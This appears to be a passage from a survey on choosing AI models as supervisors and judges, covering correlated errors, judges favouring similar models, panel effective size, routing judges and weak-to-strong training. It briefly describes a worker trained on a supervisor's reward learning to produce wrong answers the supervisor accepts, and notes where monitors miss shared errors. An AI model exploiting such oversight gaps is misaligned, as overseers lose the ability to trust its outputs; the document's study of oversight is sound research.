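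*Great Models Think Alike* used CAPA to test whether judges favour similar models. Nine judges assessed free-text answers by 39 models to 8,707 hard questions in 14 domains, without an answer key. The researchers used the models' answers to multiple-choice versions of the same questions to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each judge. Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, even though Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% on the multiple-choice version and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%.

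Across all the pairs, the judges' scores correlated with the model's similarity to the judge at 0.84 on average. Accuracy explains some of this, because accurate models tend to be more similar to capable judges. When the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was 0.60 to 0.65 for the five smallest judges and 0.35 to 0.45 for the four largest. The remaining correlation is consistent with judges accepting mistakes they share, but a preference for familiar reasoning would produce the same pattern. Proving the cause would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable, which the researchers describe as an open problem.

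### Accurate models tend to make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used a measure closer to r. They counted how often two models chose the same wrong option when both answered a question wrongly. Their data came from two public leaderboards.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Expected if models chose wrong options at random | Observed |
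|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 33% | 60% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 13% | 42% |

Nearly every pair of models agreed more than random choice would predict. Some of the extra agreement probably comes from the questions, since some wrong options are more plausible than others. This agreement still matters when choosing a supervisor, because the supervisor will miss a wrong option that both models choose, whatever the reason.

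Kim and colleagues then estimated what makes two models agree on wrong answers. The last row of this table is the sum of their estimates for each model's accuracy and for the combination of the two.

| Characteristic of the pair | Added agreement, HuggingFace | Added agreement, Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | 6.6 points | 2.2 points |
| Same base architecture | 7.6 points | No data |
| Both models one standard deviation above average accuracy | 5.0 points | 13.5 points |

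On Helm, two models' agreement on wrong answers rose about six times as much when both were accurate as when both came from the same company. So a developer who replaces a supervisor from the worker's own company with a more accurate one from another company may not reduce shared errors.

Models from different companies can also make nearly identical errors. On Helm, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong. Those questions made up about 22% of the total. Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between the two models. By comparison, two Llama models, one of which Meta built from the other's language model, gave the same answer to 97% of the questions they both got wrong.

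To see how this affects judging, Kim and colleagues treated one model's answers as the answer key for all the others. The resulting error in a worker's score is

Judged accuracy − true accuracy = share of questions with the same wrong answer − share that only the worker gets right

In the invented case, the related model would overrate the worker by 20 − 6 = 14 points, and the unrelated model would underrate it by 12 − 8 = 4 points. The judges on the leaderboard overrated models that were weaker than themselves, especially those from their own company, and underrated models that were stronger. The leaderboard result came from a simulation of the solver model, and a real judge that reads the worker's reasoning may behave differently.

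*Great Models Think Alike* also found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. The paper sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared only models from different developers within each group. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, which is evidence against one possible explanation, that strong models fail only on hard questions where every model picks the same wrong option.

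Faulty answer keys could also explain shared errors, since two good models may agree on a correct answer that the key marks wrong. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checked this for small models answering estimation questions. An audit flagged 5.5% of the answers in the key as possible errors, and removing those questions changed the models' average error per question by only 5.3%. Faulty keys could matter more on other tests.

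Evidence on recent leading models is thinner and more mixed. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models sometimes gave the same wrong answers to graduate science questions with high confidence, but the sample was only 46 questions. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared the mistakes Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 made when checking agents' work against a rubric. Their errors overlapped by 16.1% on average in research tasks and 20.6% in coding.

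Those overlaps need a baseline before they can be called low. If overlap means the errors that two judges share as a proportion of all the errors that either makes, two independent judges would overlap by 11% if each were wrong 20% of the time, and by 18% if each were wrong 30% of the time. So the figures show that the three judges aren't interchangeable, but not that their errors are independent.

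### How much a different developer helps

Choosing a supervisor from another family usually lowers the correlation between its errors and the worker's, but this doesn't guarantee fewer shared errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, separate the two. Suppose two models each judge a set of false claims, the first wrongly accepting a share p₁ and the second a share p₂, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors. Then

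Share of false claims that both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. If a worker accepts 20% of the false claims and a related supervisor accepts 15%, with a correlation of 0.40 between their errors, both accept 3.0 + 5.7 = 8.7% of the false claims. With an unrelated supervisor that accepts 25% and a correlation of 0.25, both accept 5.0 + 4.3 = 9.3%. Slightly more false claims get past both models with the unrelated supervisor, even though its errors are less correlated with the worker's, because it makes more errors overall.

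Gorbett and colleagues measured shared errors in 15 open models from five families, using five sets of claims. Their main results come from two kinds of probes, simple classifiers that classify claims as true or false based on a model's internal activity instead of its written answer.

| Probe | Error correlation, same family | Error correlation, different families | Both accept a false claim, same family | Both accept a false claim, different families |
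|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.36 | 0.26 | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Logistic regression | 0.42 | 0.35 | 8.4% | 8.9% |

With both probes, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation, but shared errors fell by less than a point with one probe and rose by half a point with the other. Shared errors in individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, partly because the sets of claims differed.

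The comparison was slightly unfair to cross-family pairs because two of the five families had only one model each. Those two models appeared only in cross-family pairs, and they were less accurate than average. When Gorbett and colleagues left out these two models, cross-family pairs shared 0.9 points fewer errors than same-family pairs with the difference-of-means probe and the same number with logistic regression. The advantage disappeared among pairs of similar size.

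These results seem to conflict with Lu and colleagues' finding that models check other families' answers more effectively. One likely reason is that Lu and colleagues' supervisors judged answers that another model had produced, whereas Gorbett and colleagues' models judged fixed claims that neither model had written. An unrelated supervisor's advantage may therefore come partly from not favoring its own family's answers. Using probes may also matter, since a probe can be right when the model's written verdict is wrong.

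In a tool-use experiment, *RubricRefine* (LeVine, Evers and colleagues, 2026) also found no clear benefit from having another developer's model check the work. GPT-4.1 wrote programs that call several tools in sequence, for example to plan a trip. Before a program ran, a verifier wrote a checklist from the task and the tools' documentation, checked the program against it and sent back any failures for repair. The average success rate was 85.2% over ten trials when GPT-4.1 verified its own programs, and 86.1% over three trials when Claude Sonnet 4.6 verified them.

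The three trials with Claude ranged from 83.3% to 89.6%, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference of four or five points. It also measured success after repair, not how many faulty programs each verifier accepted. There may also have been little room for improvement, since all seven models LeVine and colleagues tested reached 84–88% when checking their own programs this way. The result shows that self-checking can work when the verifier has a detailed outside standard, but it comes from only one pairing.

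Relying on an outside standard creates another way to share an error. When LeVine and colleagues replaced the parameter names in the documentation with plausible but wrong ones, success fell from 83% to 42% with checking and from 71% to 60% without it. The drop was larger with checking because the verifier treated the wrong names as requirements and had correct programs changed to match. A verifier from another developer would have read the same documentation, so changing the model is unlikely to fix this.

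*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested how well models found 150 errors planted in 30 code samples, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4 was not significantly better at finding the errors than Opus 4.6 was in a fresh session, where it saw only the finished work. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller and older model, also did no better than Opus.

The reviewers found partly different errors. Two Opus reviews overlapped by 52%, while an Opus review and one by another model overlapped by 37–46%. An Opus review combined with one by another company's model found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two Opus reviews. But two GPT-5.4 reviews did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4's ability may explain the improvement just as well as its difference from Opus. The records of the Opus reviews are also weaker evidence, because they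 don't include the model's raw output, and Song excluded one run whose origin was uncertain.

*A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) examined 18 models from six families and found linked errors between families as well as within them. Judges more strongly linked to the models they assessed were more likely to endorse wrong answers. In the study of estimation questions, models from the same family were not distinguishably more correlated than models from different families. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and decision models, a different kind of judge.

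### Measuring shared error in a particular pair

Model family is therefore only a proxy for shared error. It makes sense to include a model from a different family among the candidate supervisors, but not to choose it without measuring how many of the worker's mistakes it accepts.

The false acceptance rate on the worker's own answers already includes shared errors, so it is the figure to use when choosing. A further test shows why a supervisor accepts wrong answers. The developer collects questions that the worker got wrong, has the candidate solve them without seeing the worker's answers, and then compares the candidate's answers with its verdicts:

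| Candidate's own answer | If it then accepts the worker's wrong answer | What may help |
|---|---|---|
| The same wrong answer | It shares the worker's error | A supervisor that makes different mistakes, or an outside source |
| A different wrong answer | It can't solve the question, and the worker's answer looks plausible to it | A more competent supervisor, or an outside source |
| The correct answer | The worker's answer misled it | Committing to its own answer first |

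The proportion of questions in the first row is r, whatever verdict the candidate gives.

The test needs a reasonable number of wrong answers in each domain. With 200 wrong answers, an r of 20% has a margin of error of about 5.5 points. If two candidates have r values of 20% and 30%, the margin on the difference is about 8 points, so 200 wrong answers are just enough to tell them apart. Overall accuracy on the same questions can't replace the test, as the invented case shows.

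Measuring shared error is much harder without an answer key. Cross-model perplexity is of little use, because the second model will usually assign high probability to a mistake it shares. Gorbett and colleagues propose asking both models about pairs of opposite claims, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". One of the two must be false, so if both models accept both claims, they share an error. The fraction of pairs on which this happens is a lower bound on the rate of shared errors.

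Suppose both models accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those they also accept the true one. The check proves the 6 shared errors but can't detect the other 4, where both models accepted only the false claim. Gorbett and colleagues applied the method to written verdicts and corrected for the models' tendency to answer yes. It detected between 30% and 78% of the shared errors, depending on the set of claims. A high result is a clear warning, but a low one is weak reassurance because models that rarely contradict themselves can share many errors without the check finding any.

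## Assigning supervisors by domain and combining several

A developer who has measured the candidates' acceptance rates in each domain can choose a supervisor for each domain instead of using one for all of them. This can work better, but the gain depends on the candidates and the mix of questions.

### An assignment in three domains

Suppose worker A answers equal numbers of questions in mathematics, code and medical facts, and gets 80%, 70% and 60% of them right. The supervisor can be A itself, or B or C, two models from other families. Each cell below gives the supervisor's true acceptance rate, its false acceptance rate and its verifier gain, which is the rise in A's accuracy if A keeps trying until the supervisor accepts an answer.

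| Supervisor | Mathematics | Code | Medical facts | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (itself) | 95% / 60%: 6 points | 95% / 55%: 10 points | 95% / 70%: 7 points | 7.8 points |
| B | 85% / 25%: 13 points | 65% / 35%: 11 points | 75% / 40%: 14 points | 12.7 points |
| C | 60% / 30%: 9 points | 80% / 20%: 20 points | 70% / 45%: 10 points | 13.1 points |

In mathematics, for example, B accepts 73 of 100 answers, and 68 of those (93%) are correct, a gain of 13 percentage points.

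C has the highest average gain of any single supervisor, but only because it does so well on code. B is better on mathematics and medical facts. If B checks those two domains and C checks code, the average gain rises to 15.7 points.

C's first place is also fragile. If code made up less than about 31% of the work and the rest were divided equally, B would be the better single supervisor. The split assignment is at least as good as either of them for any mix of work.

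Having A judge its own answers gives the smallest gain in every domain but rejects the fewest correct answers. With 100 questions in each domain, A gets 210 right across all domains. The split assignment rejects 41 of those, while A rejects 10 or 11 when it judges itself. This difference matters if a person has to review every rejection.

### How many labelled answers the choice needs

In practice, a developer would have to estimate these rates from labelled answers. On medical facts, B accepts 40% of the wrong answers and C accepts 45%. If each supervisor judges 100 wrong answers, the margin of error on the difference is about 14 points, nearly three times the 5-point difference. To narrow the margin to 5 points, each supervisor would have to judge about 750 wrong answers.

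Having both supervisors judge the same answers reduces the number needed. If their errors have a correlation of 0.4, about 450 wrong answers are enough, because the supervisors often both catch or both miss a wrong answer, and those cases don't affect the comparison. Even then, 100 answers leave a margin of error of about 11 points.

Wrong answers are also hardest to collect in the domains where the worker is strongest. Collecting 100 takes about 250 medical questions but 500 mathematics questions.

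The developer doesn't need to know every rate precisely, though. With p again the worker's accuracy, and T and F the true and false acceptance rates,

Odds that an accepted answer is correct = p/(1 − p) × T/F

The worker's accuracy is the same whichever supervisor checks it, so the supervisor with the higher T/F has the higher gain. C is better in code, with a ratio of 4.0 compared with 1.9 for B, and B is better in mathematics, with 3.4 compared with 2.0 for C. With 100 wrong answers in each domain, plus the correct answers collected along the way, both differences are larger than chance would usually produce, although the difference in mathematics is only just large enough. On medical facts the ratios are 1.9 for B and 1.6 for C, which are too close for the same amount of data to show which supervisor is better.

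Neither supervisor is good enough for medical answers, so collecting more labels to choose between them would probably be a poor use of money. The medical answers that B accepts are still wrong 26% of the time, and those that C accepts are wrong 30% of the time. Both supervisors check facts from memory, and they may well have learned the same mistakes as A.

Suppose instead that a reference text cut either supervisor's false acceptance rate to 10% and left its true acceptance rate unchanged. Then 92% of the answers B accepts would be correct, and 91% of those C accepts. The text would raise this percentage by about 18 points for B and 21 for C, while choosing B over C, with the text, would raise it by less than one point.

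### Choosing a supervisor for each answer

A domain is a coarse guide, since a supervisor that judges code well in general may still do badly on long programs. A router picks supervisors for each answer separately. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Who Judges the Judge?*, built a router called Jury-on-Demand for judging summaries and answers based on retrieved documents. It works in three steps:

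1. Ten models score a set of answers that people have already scored.
2. For each judge, task and aspect of quality, a small statistical model learns to predict whether the judge's score will be close to the human one. It uses features of the text such as its length, reading difficulty and topic.
3. For each new answer, the system selects the judges with the highest predicted reliability and averages their scores, giving more weight to the more reliable ones.

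Suppose the system selects three judges with predicted reliabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, and they score an answer 1, 3 and 3. The plain average is 2.33. The average weighted by reliability is (0.9 × 1 + 0.6 × 3 + 0.5 × 3)/2.0 = 2.10, which is closer to the most reliable judge's score.

The researchers measured success with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings and equals 1 when they have the same order and about 0 when they are unrelated. Jury-on-Demand reached a tau of 0.68 with human scores when judging whether retrieved documents support an answer. Averaging all ten judges gave 0.58, the best single judge gave 0.63, and a fixed panel with weights fitted to human scores gave 0.65. Most of the improvement over a plain average therefore came from fitting the judges' weights to human scores, and choosing judges separately for each answer added another 0.03.

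The router learned some patterns that a domain label would not capture. Gemini 2.0 Flash judged short answers about as well as the other models, but it often gave full marks to unsupported content in long answers, and the router chose it much less often for long answers. The best judge also depended on the aspect of quality being judged. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was often the strongest single judge of whether a summary was faithful to its source, but one of the weakest judges of whether it was complete.

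### Deciding which judges are worth calling

An accurate judge may still be a waste of money if it repeats what the others have already found. Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels*, therefore measure a judge's value relative to the panel it would join:

Value of judge j to panel S = error of S − error of S with j added

The error is the expected squared difference between the correct label and the prediction made from the judges' verdicts. Suppose half the answers are correct and one judge is right 80% of the time on both correct and incorrect answers. The prediction then assigns 80% probability to the judge's verdict, and the error is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Adding a judge that always gives the same verdict as the first leaves the error at 0.16, so the second judge's value is zero. Adding an equally accurate judge with independent errors instead lowers the error to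 about 0.118, so that judge's value is about 0.042.

Zhu and colleagues call a judge a copy if it adds nothing, a complement if it helps in general, and a specialist if it helps only on a certain group of cases. One judge can be both a complement and a specialist. Their procedure starts with an empty panel and keeps adding the most valuable judge, measured on labelled examples, until no remaining judge reduces the error by more than 0.005. It then repeats the search within each group of cases to find specialists.

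The table shows how often each arrangement agreed with the reference labels.

| Test | Best single judge | All judges | Routed judges | Average number called when routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which answer follows the instruction (LLMBar) | 68.2% | 66.9% | 73.3% | 3.5 |
| Whether school-mathematics reasoning is valid | 62.5% | 66.7% | 68.4% | 2.9 |
| Which answer users preferred (Arena100K) | 62.6% | 61.9% | 62.6% | 1.0 |
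| Whether solutions to harder mathematics are right (MATH-500) | 91.7% | 93.1% | 92.0% | 1.7 |

Routing helped most on LLMBar, which mixes ordinary cases with several types of deliberately misleading ones. On Arena100K, the procedure stopped after one judge because the others added too little, and on MATH-500, calling every judge worked better than routing. Even on LLMBar, a trained method for combining all seven judges had a slightly lower squared error than routing (0.180 against 0.188), but it took twice as many calls.

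A router can use only the information available before it calls the judges. In the LLMBar test, the system got each case's type from the dataset's own labels. A deployed system would have to infer the type, so it would probably score below 73.3%. In a test of safety judgements, Zhu and colleagues ruled out routing by the human safety labels for the same reason and used the output of an automatic classifier instead.

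### When the router misreads the domain

In the invented assignment, the effect of a routing error depends on which domains the router confuses. If it classifies a mathematics question as medical, nothing changes, because B checks both. If it classifies a code question as mathematics, B instead of C checks the answer, and the gain on that question falls from 20 points to 11. Sending a mathematics or medical question to C lowers the gain by about 4 points.

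If the router always chose the wrong one of the two supervisors, the average gain would be 10.0 points. If it chose wrongly for 20% of the questions in each domain, the gain would be 14.6 points, still above the 13.1 points from using C throughout. The split remains better than using C throughout until the router gets about 47% of its choices wrong.

This assignment still works despite so many misreadings because B and C are both fairly useful in every domain. Each misreading would do more harm if a specialist were no better than guessing outside its own domain. Li and colleagues also found that only some of the patterns their router had learned still held in domains it had not trained on, so routing rules may not carry over to new material.

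A router's predictions can help identify answers that the jury may misjudge. In Li and colleagues' tests, the judges selected for an answer tended to have lower predicted reliability when the jury misjudged it. A developer could therefore set a minimum predicted reliability and send an answer to a person when no judge reaches it.

### How much evidence a panel carries

Another option is to have several supervisors judge every answer. Suppose A's medical answers pass only if B and C both accept them. If their errors were independent, B and C would both accept 52.5% of the correct answers and 18% of the wrong ones, and the gain would be 21 points, compared with 14 for B alone. If their verdicts had a correlation of 0.4 on both correct and wrong answers, they would both accept 60% of the correct answers and 28% of the wrong ones. The gain would then be 17 points, which is still 3 more than with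 B alone.

The effective number of judges expresses this loss for a panel of any size. The average of n independent errors has 1/n of the variance of a single error. If the errors of each pair of judges have an average correlation of r, the variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)r. The panel then carries as much evidence as a smaller number of independent judges:

Effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

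In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven families. The models read pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted a verdict as an error if it differed from the majority of 100 human annotators. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent ones. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 1/0.391, or about 2.6, independent ones.

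The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member, Qwen3-32B, 71.8%. Nine judges with the same individual error rates but independent errors would have reached about 94%. On two related tests, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. These results favour a single supervisor only if the developer has tested the candidates, because a developer can't know in advance which judge will be best.

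Better ways of combining the votes barely helped. Weighting the judges by their accuracy raised the score from 72.0% to 72.2%. Across four tests, the stable methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and an independent one. Asking the judges to reason first made the problem slightly worse by raising the average correlation to 0.456.

Ambiguity in some of the sentence pairs doesn't explain most of the correlation, although a judge that disagrees with most annotators on an ambiguous pair isn't clearly wrong. On the 179 pairs where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.67 independent judges.

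### Choosing panel members from different families

In Kohli's study, judges from different families made only slightly less correlated errors than judges from the same family. The error correlation was 0.44 between the two OpenAI models and between the two Meta models, and it averaged 0.39 for pairs from different families. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number from 2.18 to 1.93, partly because the best judges tended to fail on the same difficult items.

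The pattern also appears among newer models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested models as judges on RewardBench, where they choose the better of two answers. Leading models from different developers had an average error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between Gemini models. The correlation between leading models and small open models was only 0.07.

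The effective number is still a poor guide to which panel will be right most often:

| Panel | Judges | Effective number, RewardBench | Majority correct, RewardBench | Majority correct, safety test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open models | 5 | 2.77 | 70.5% | 69.0% |
| Gemini models | 3 | 1.64 | 88.2% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 1.41 | 93.3% | 68.0% |
| All six leading models | 6 | 1.88 | 90.0% | 67.3% |
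| Six leading and five small models | 11 | 3.83 | 91.5% | 71.3% |

On RewardBench, the three judges with the lowest effective number had the most accurate majority because each was right about 92% of the time. Less accurate judges added more independent evidence but also more mistakes. On the safety test, PKU-SafeRLHF, the leading models were only slightly more accurate than the small ones, and the mixed panel did best. Weaker judges from outside the leading group therefore seem most useful in domains where the leading models are not far ahead.

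The effective number matters more when a developer tests whether a difference between two systems is real. If ten judges each vote on the same 100 pairs of answers, the 1,000 votes are not independent observations. When Hossain and colleagues treated such votes as independent, with small open models on one group of questions, 79% of their repeated samples showed a significant difference. This fell to 52% when they counted each pair of answers once.

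The average correlation can also hide which judges fail together. Hossain and colleagues simulated a panel in which a few judges shared a weakness, and found that the average correlation could fall even as the majority vote became less reliable. A developer should therefore look at the correlation for each pair as well as the average.

Varying the model seems more useful than varying the prompt. In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) ran seven models with three prompts each to check whether product descriptions supported particular claims, such as that a laptop stand was silver. One judge from each of three model families, all with the same prompt, reached 91.8% accuracy, while one model with three prompts reached 89.9%. The full set of 21 judges had an average error correlation of 0.36, so it was equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges.

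Unlike in Kohli's study, no single judge here beat the panel, whose majority was 95.0% accurate. But the comparison is biased towards the panel. For 89% of the products, the reference label was the original computer-generated label, which the researchers accepted because the panel's majority agreed with it. If the majority was wrong about one of these products, a judge that got it right would be marked wrong. An expert check suggested that about 2.4% of these labels were wrong, which is similar to the panel's lead of about two points over the strongest model family.

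### Deciding which verdicts to doubt

The reliability of a panel's unanimous verdict can vary by task. In Scarinci and colleagues' study, an expert found no errors in 100 cases where all 21 judges agreed with the original label. Kohli's nine judges were wrong in 9.1% of the cases where they were unanimous.

Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, look for signs of trouble other than disagreement. They tested panels of 5 to 17 judges on five benchmarks, where the majority was wrong on 19% to 37% of the items. Their method gives each verdict a risk score without using any correct answers. The score combines three measurements:

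- how close the panel's overall preference is to an even split
- how uncertain each judge is, and how far its confidence departs from what the other judges' verdicts would predict
- how much the verdicts change when the researchers swap the order of the answers or reword the instructions

The method converts each measurement to a percentile between 0 and 1, so that 0.9 means riskier than 90% of other items. If the percentiles are u, c and s, then

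Risk = 1 − ((1 − u)(1 − c)(1 − s))^(1/3)

One clear warning raises this risk score more than it would raise a plain average. For example, percentiles of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5 average 0.63 but give a risk score of 0.71.

On the general-knowledge test MMLU, the panel's majority was wrong on 23% of all items but 6.2% of the half with the lowest risk. A person could then review the other half. On preferences between chatbot answers, the error rate was 34% overall and 19.5% in the lower-risk half, which is still too high to accept the verdicts unchecked.

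Ba and colleagues found that their score was better than simpler measures at detecting errors on which most of the judges agreed. But the simpler measures provide much of the benefit. With one of them, the lower-risk half of MMLU had an error rate of 7.9%. None of these measures is likely to reveal a mistake that every judge makes confidently under every wording and order.

### Settling disagreements before a weaker judge

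When models vote, those with different knowledge can't correct one another. Debate lets them respond to each other, but each side must keep defending its first answer even after hearing a better argument. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests a method that lets the models change their answers.

Two stronger models first answer a question independently. If their answers differ, each reads the other's argument, identifies the premise or step they disagree on, and then keeps its answer or adopts the other model's. The exchange ends when they agree or after five turns. A weaker judge then reads the exchange and gives the final answer.

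The researchers used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which exactly one of the two models was right at the start. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. The last column of the table shows how often the more accurate of the two models was right before any discussion.

| Pair of models | Judge alone | Judge reads independent advice | Debate | Disagreement resolution | Stronger model alone |
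|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | 19.2% | 59.3% | 52.2% | 56.5% | 64.4% |
| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | 19.9% | 54.6% | 46.3% | 67.6% | 64.9% |
| Average | 19.6% | 57.0% | 49.2% | 62.1% | 64.6% |

Disagreement resolution clearly beat debate, but on average it did slightly worse than accepting the stronger model's answer. It did better only with GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2. A developer who already knows which model is stronger in the domain may therefore gain little from disagreement resolution. It is probably more useful when neither model is clearly stronger, or when a question draws on both models' specialities, although the study didn't test those cases separately.

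The judge also did very little supervising. The two models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and in Jiang and colleagues' counts for GPT-4o-mini, the judge adopted the agreed answer 605 times out of 607. The result therefore depended almost entirely on whether the models agreed on the right answer. When they agreed on a wrong one, which the researchers call an agreement trap, the judge almost never caught it.

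Agreement traps were common for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 on Humanity's Last Exam, the hardest of the three question sets. Judges were correct about 38% of the time after disagreement resolution and about 57% after reading independent advice. The models were often confident when they kept or adopted a wrong answer, so their confidence was a poor indicator of errors.

The advantage over debate also disappeared with better judges. For GPT-4o and Claude, disagreement resolution beat debate by 6.3 points on average with the weakest judges, but trailed it by 3.7 and 2.8 points with stronger ones. Jiang and colleagues assume both models are honestly trying to find the right answer, so the results don't apply to a model trying to mislead its supervisor.

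### When the choice of judge matters less

In some studies, the way a judge was used mattered more than the choice of judge. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) examined whether judges could tell which of two models was more capable when both had solved a problem correctly. The researchers used the verdicts to predict how well the models would do on harder problems. The judge either compared two solutions side by side or rated each one separately from 1 to 10.

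Side-by-side comparison had an average squared error of 0.26 on the study's scale of capability, and separate ratings had 1.01. Switching between the two formats typically changed the error by 0.78, while switching among the three strongest candidate judges typically changed it by 0.30. Combining several judges was little better than using one well-chosen judge.

One physics problem shows why the format mattered. The judge, Kimi K2 Thinking, rated both solutions 6, so the ratings could not separate the models. When it saw the solutions together, it picked the more capable model's solution whichever came first. That solution contained a small mathematical error that the judge never mentioned, so a format that is good for ranking models isn't necessarily good for catching mistakes.

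A change of 0.30 is also large compared with an average error of 0.26. The choice of judge still mattered in *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation*, though less than the format. All the candidates were among the strongest models available at the time, so the study can't show what would happen with a much weaker judge.

Instructions can limit a judge as well. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared predictions of human preferences based on written criteria with predictions from models trained directly on people's choices. It covered seven fields, including mathematics, journalism and fiction, and the written criteria missed part of what people preferred in every one. The researchers also tried judges of different sizes and families to check that weak judges weren't the cause. If a rubric leaves out something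 that matters, a better judge may only apply the incomplete rubric more accurately.

Access to evidence can also matter more than the choice of judge, as it did in Kumar and colleagues' study of faithfulness to a source text.

These results are consistent with assigning supervisors by domain, because they mostly compare judges of similar ability. The developer should improve the evidence or the format first on medical facts, where B and C are close. In code, where C's gain is 9 points higher than B's, it makes sense to choose the supervisor first.

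## Choosing supervisors whose judgements train another model

The effect of a supervisor's mistakes on the worker it trains depends on what the supervisor supplies. If it supplies labels or example answers, the worker learns to imitate them, although it may not pick up every mistake. If it supplies a reward, the worker can learn to produce more of the wrong answers that the supervisor accepts, because they score as well as right ones.

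Training a worker with a supervisor's judgements as the reward can make the supervisor much less accurate, even though the supervisor itself doesn't change. Suppose a supervisor accepts 20% of a worker's hesitant wrong answers and 70% of its confident ones. At first, 90% of the wrong answers are hesitant, so the false acceptance rate is 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 70% = 25%. If training reverses the proportions, the rate rises to 65%, which a test run before training would not have shown.

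### Training a stronger model on a weaker model's labels

In weak-to-strong training, a more capable model learns from labels made by a less capable one. Researchers usually call the worker the student in this setting. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced the method at OpenAI as a stand-in for a future problem, in which people have to supervise models more capable than themselves. It had four steps:

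1. They trained a small model on correct labels for a task, to serve as the supervisor.
2. The supervisor labelled new examples, making some mistakes.
3. They trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels.
4. For comparison, they trained the same large model on correct labels.

The result is the share of the possible improvement that the student achieves:

Performance gap recovered = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − supervisor's accuracy)

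If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the comparison model 80%, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the comparison model. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would recover none of it.

Students nearly always beat their supervisors, but the margin depended on the task. On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when a model of roughly GPT-2's level supervised it. On chess puzzles, students could recover over 40% if the supervisor was not far behind, but almost nothing with the weakest supervisors. When predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people would prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%.

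How well each remedy worked also depended on the task. Training a series of intermediate models, each on the labels of the one before, helped in chess but did little for the language tasks and nothing for predicting preferences. On the language tasks, rewarding the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the label, helped more. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, this raised the median recovery from about 25% to nearly 80%.

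Students learned some of their supervisors' mistakes. When the capability gap was large, accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as the student learned the supervisor's errors. On the language tasks, stopping training at peak accuracy would have raised recovery by about 15 percentage points, but identifying the peak requires correct labels. Larger students copied fewer of the errors than smaller ones.

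Newer models have long since replaced all of these. The supervisors had also learned from correct labels, which a developer may not have for the tasks where weak-to-strong training would be most useful.

### What the supervisor knows and the student doesn't

Burns and colleagues attributed the gains to elicitation, meaning the student already has the relevant knowledge and the labels bring it out. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* tested whether students also learn what only the supervisor knew. The researchers paired four supervisors of 1–3 billion parameters with three students of 7–9 billion, and trained each pair on 15 of the language tasks.

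| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student trained on the supervisor's labels | 82.5% |
| Student trained on correct labels | 86.3% |
| Estimated ceiling if the student also learned everything only the supervisor knew | 89.2% |

The supervisors were weaker only in general capability. They had trained on the tasks, so they began ahead of the students.

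Students gained more on tasks where their mistakes differed more from the supervisor's. The correlation between a student's gain and its similarity to the supervisor, as measured by CAPA, was −0.85. Much of this reflected differences in accuracy. Controlling for the accuracy gap weakened the correlation to −0.35, which was still distinguishable from zero.

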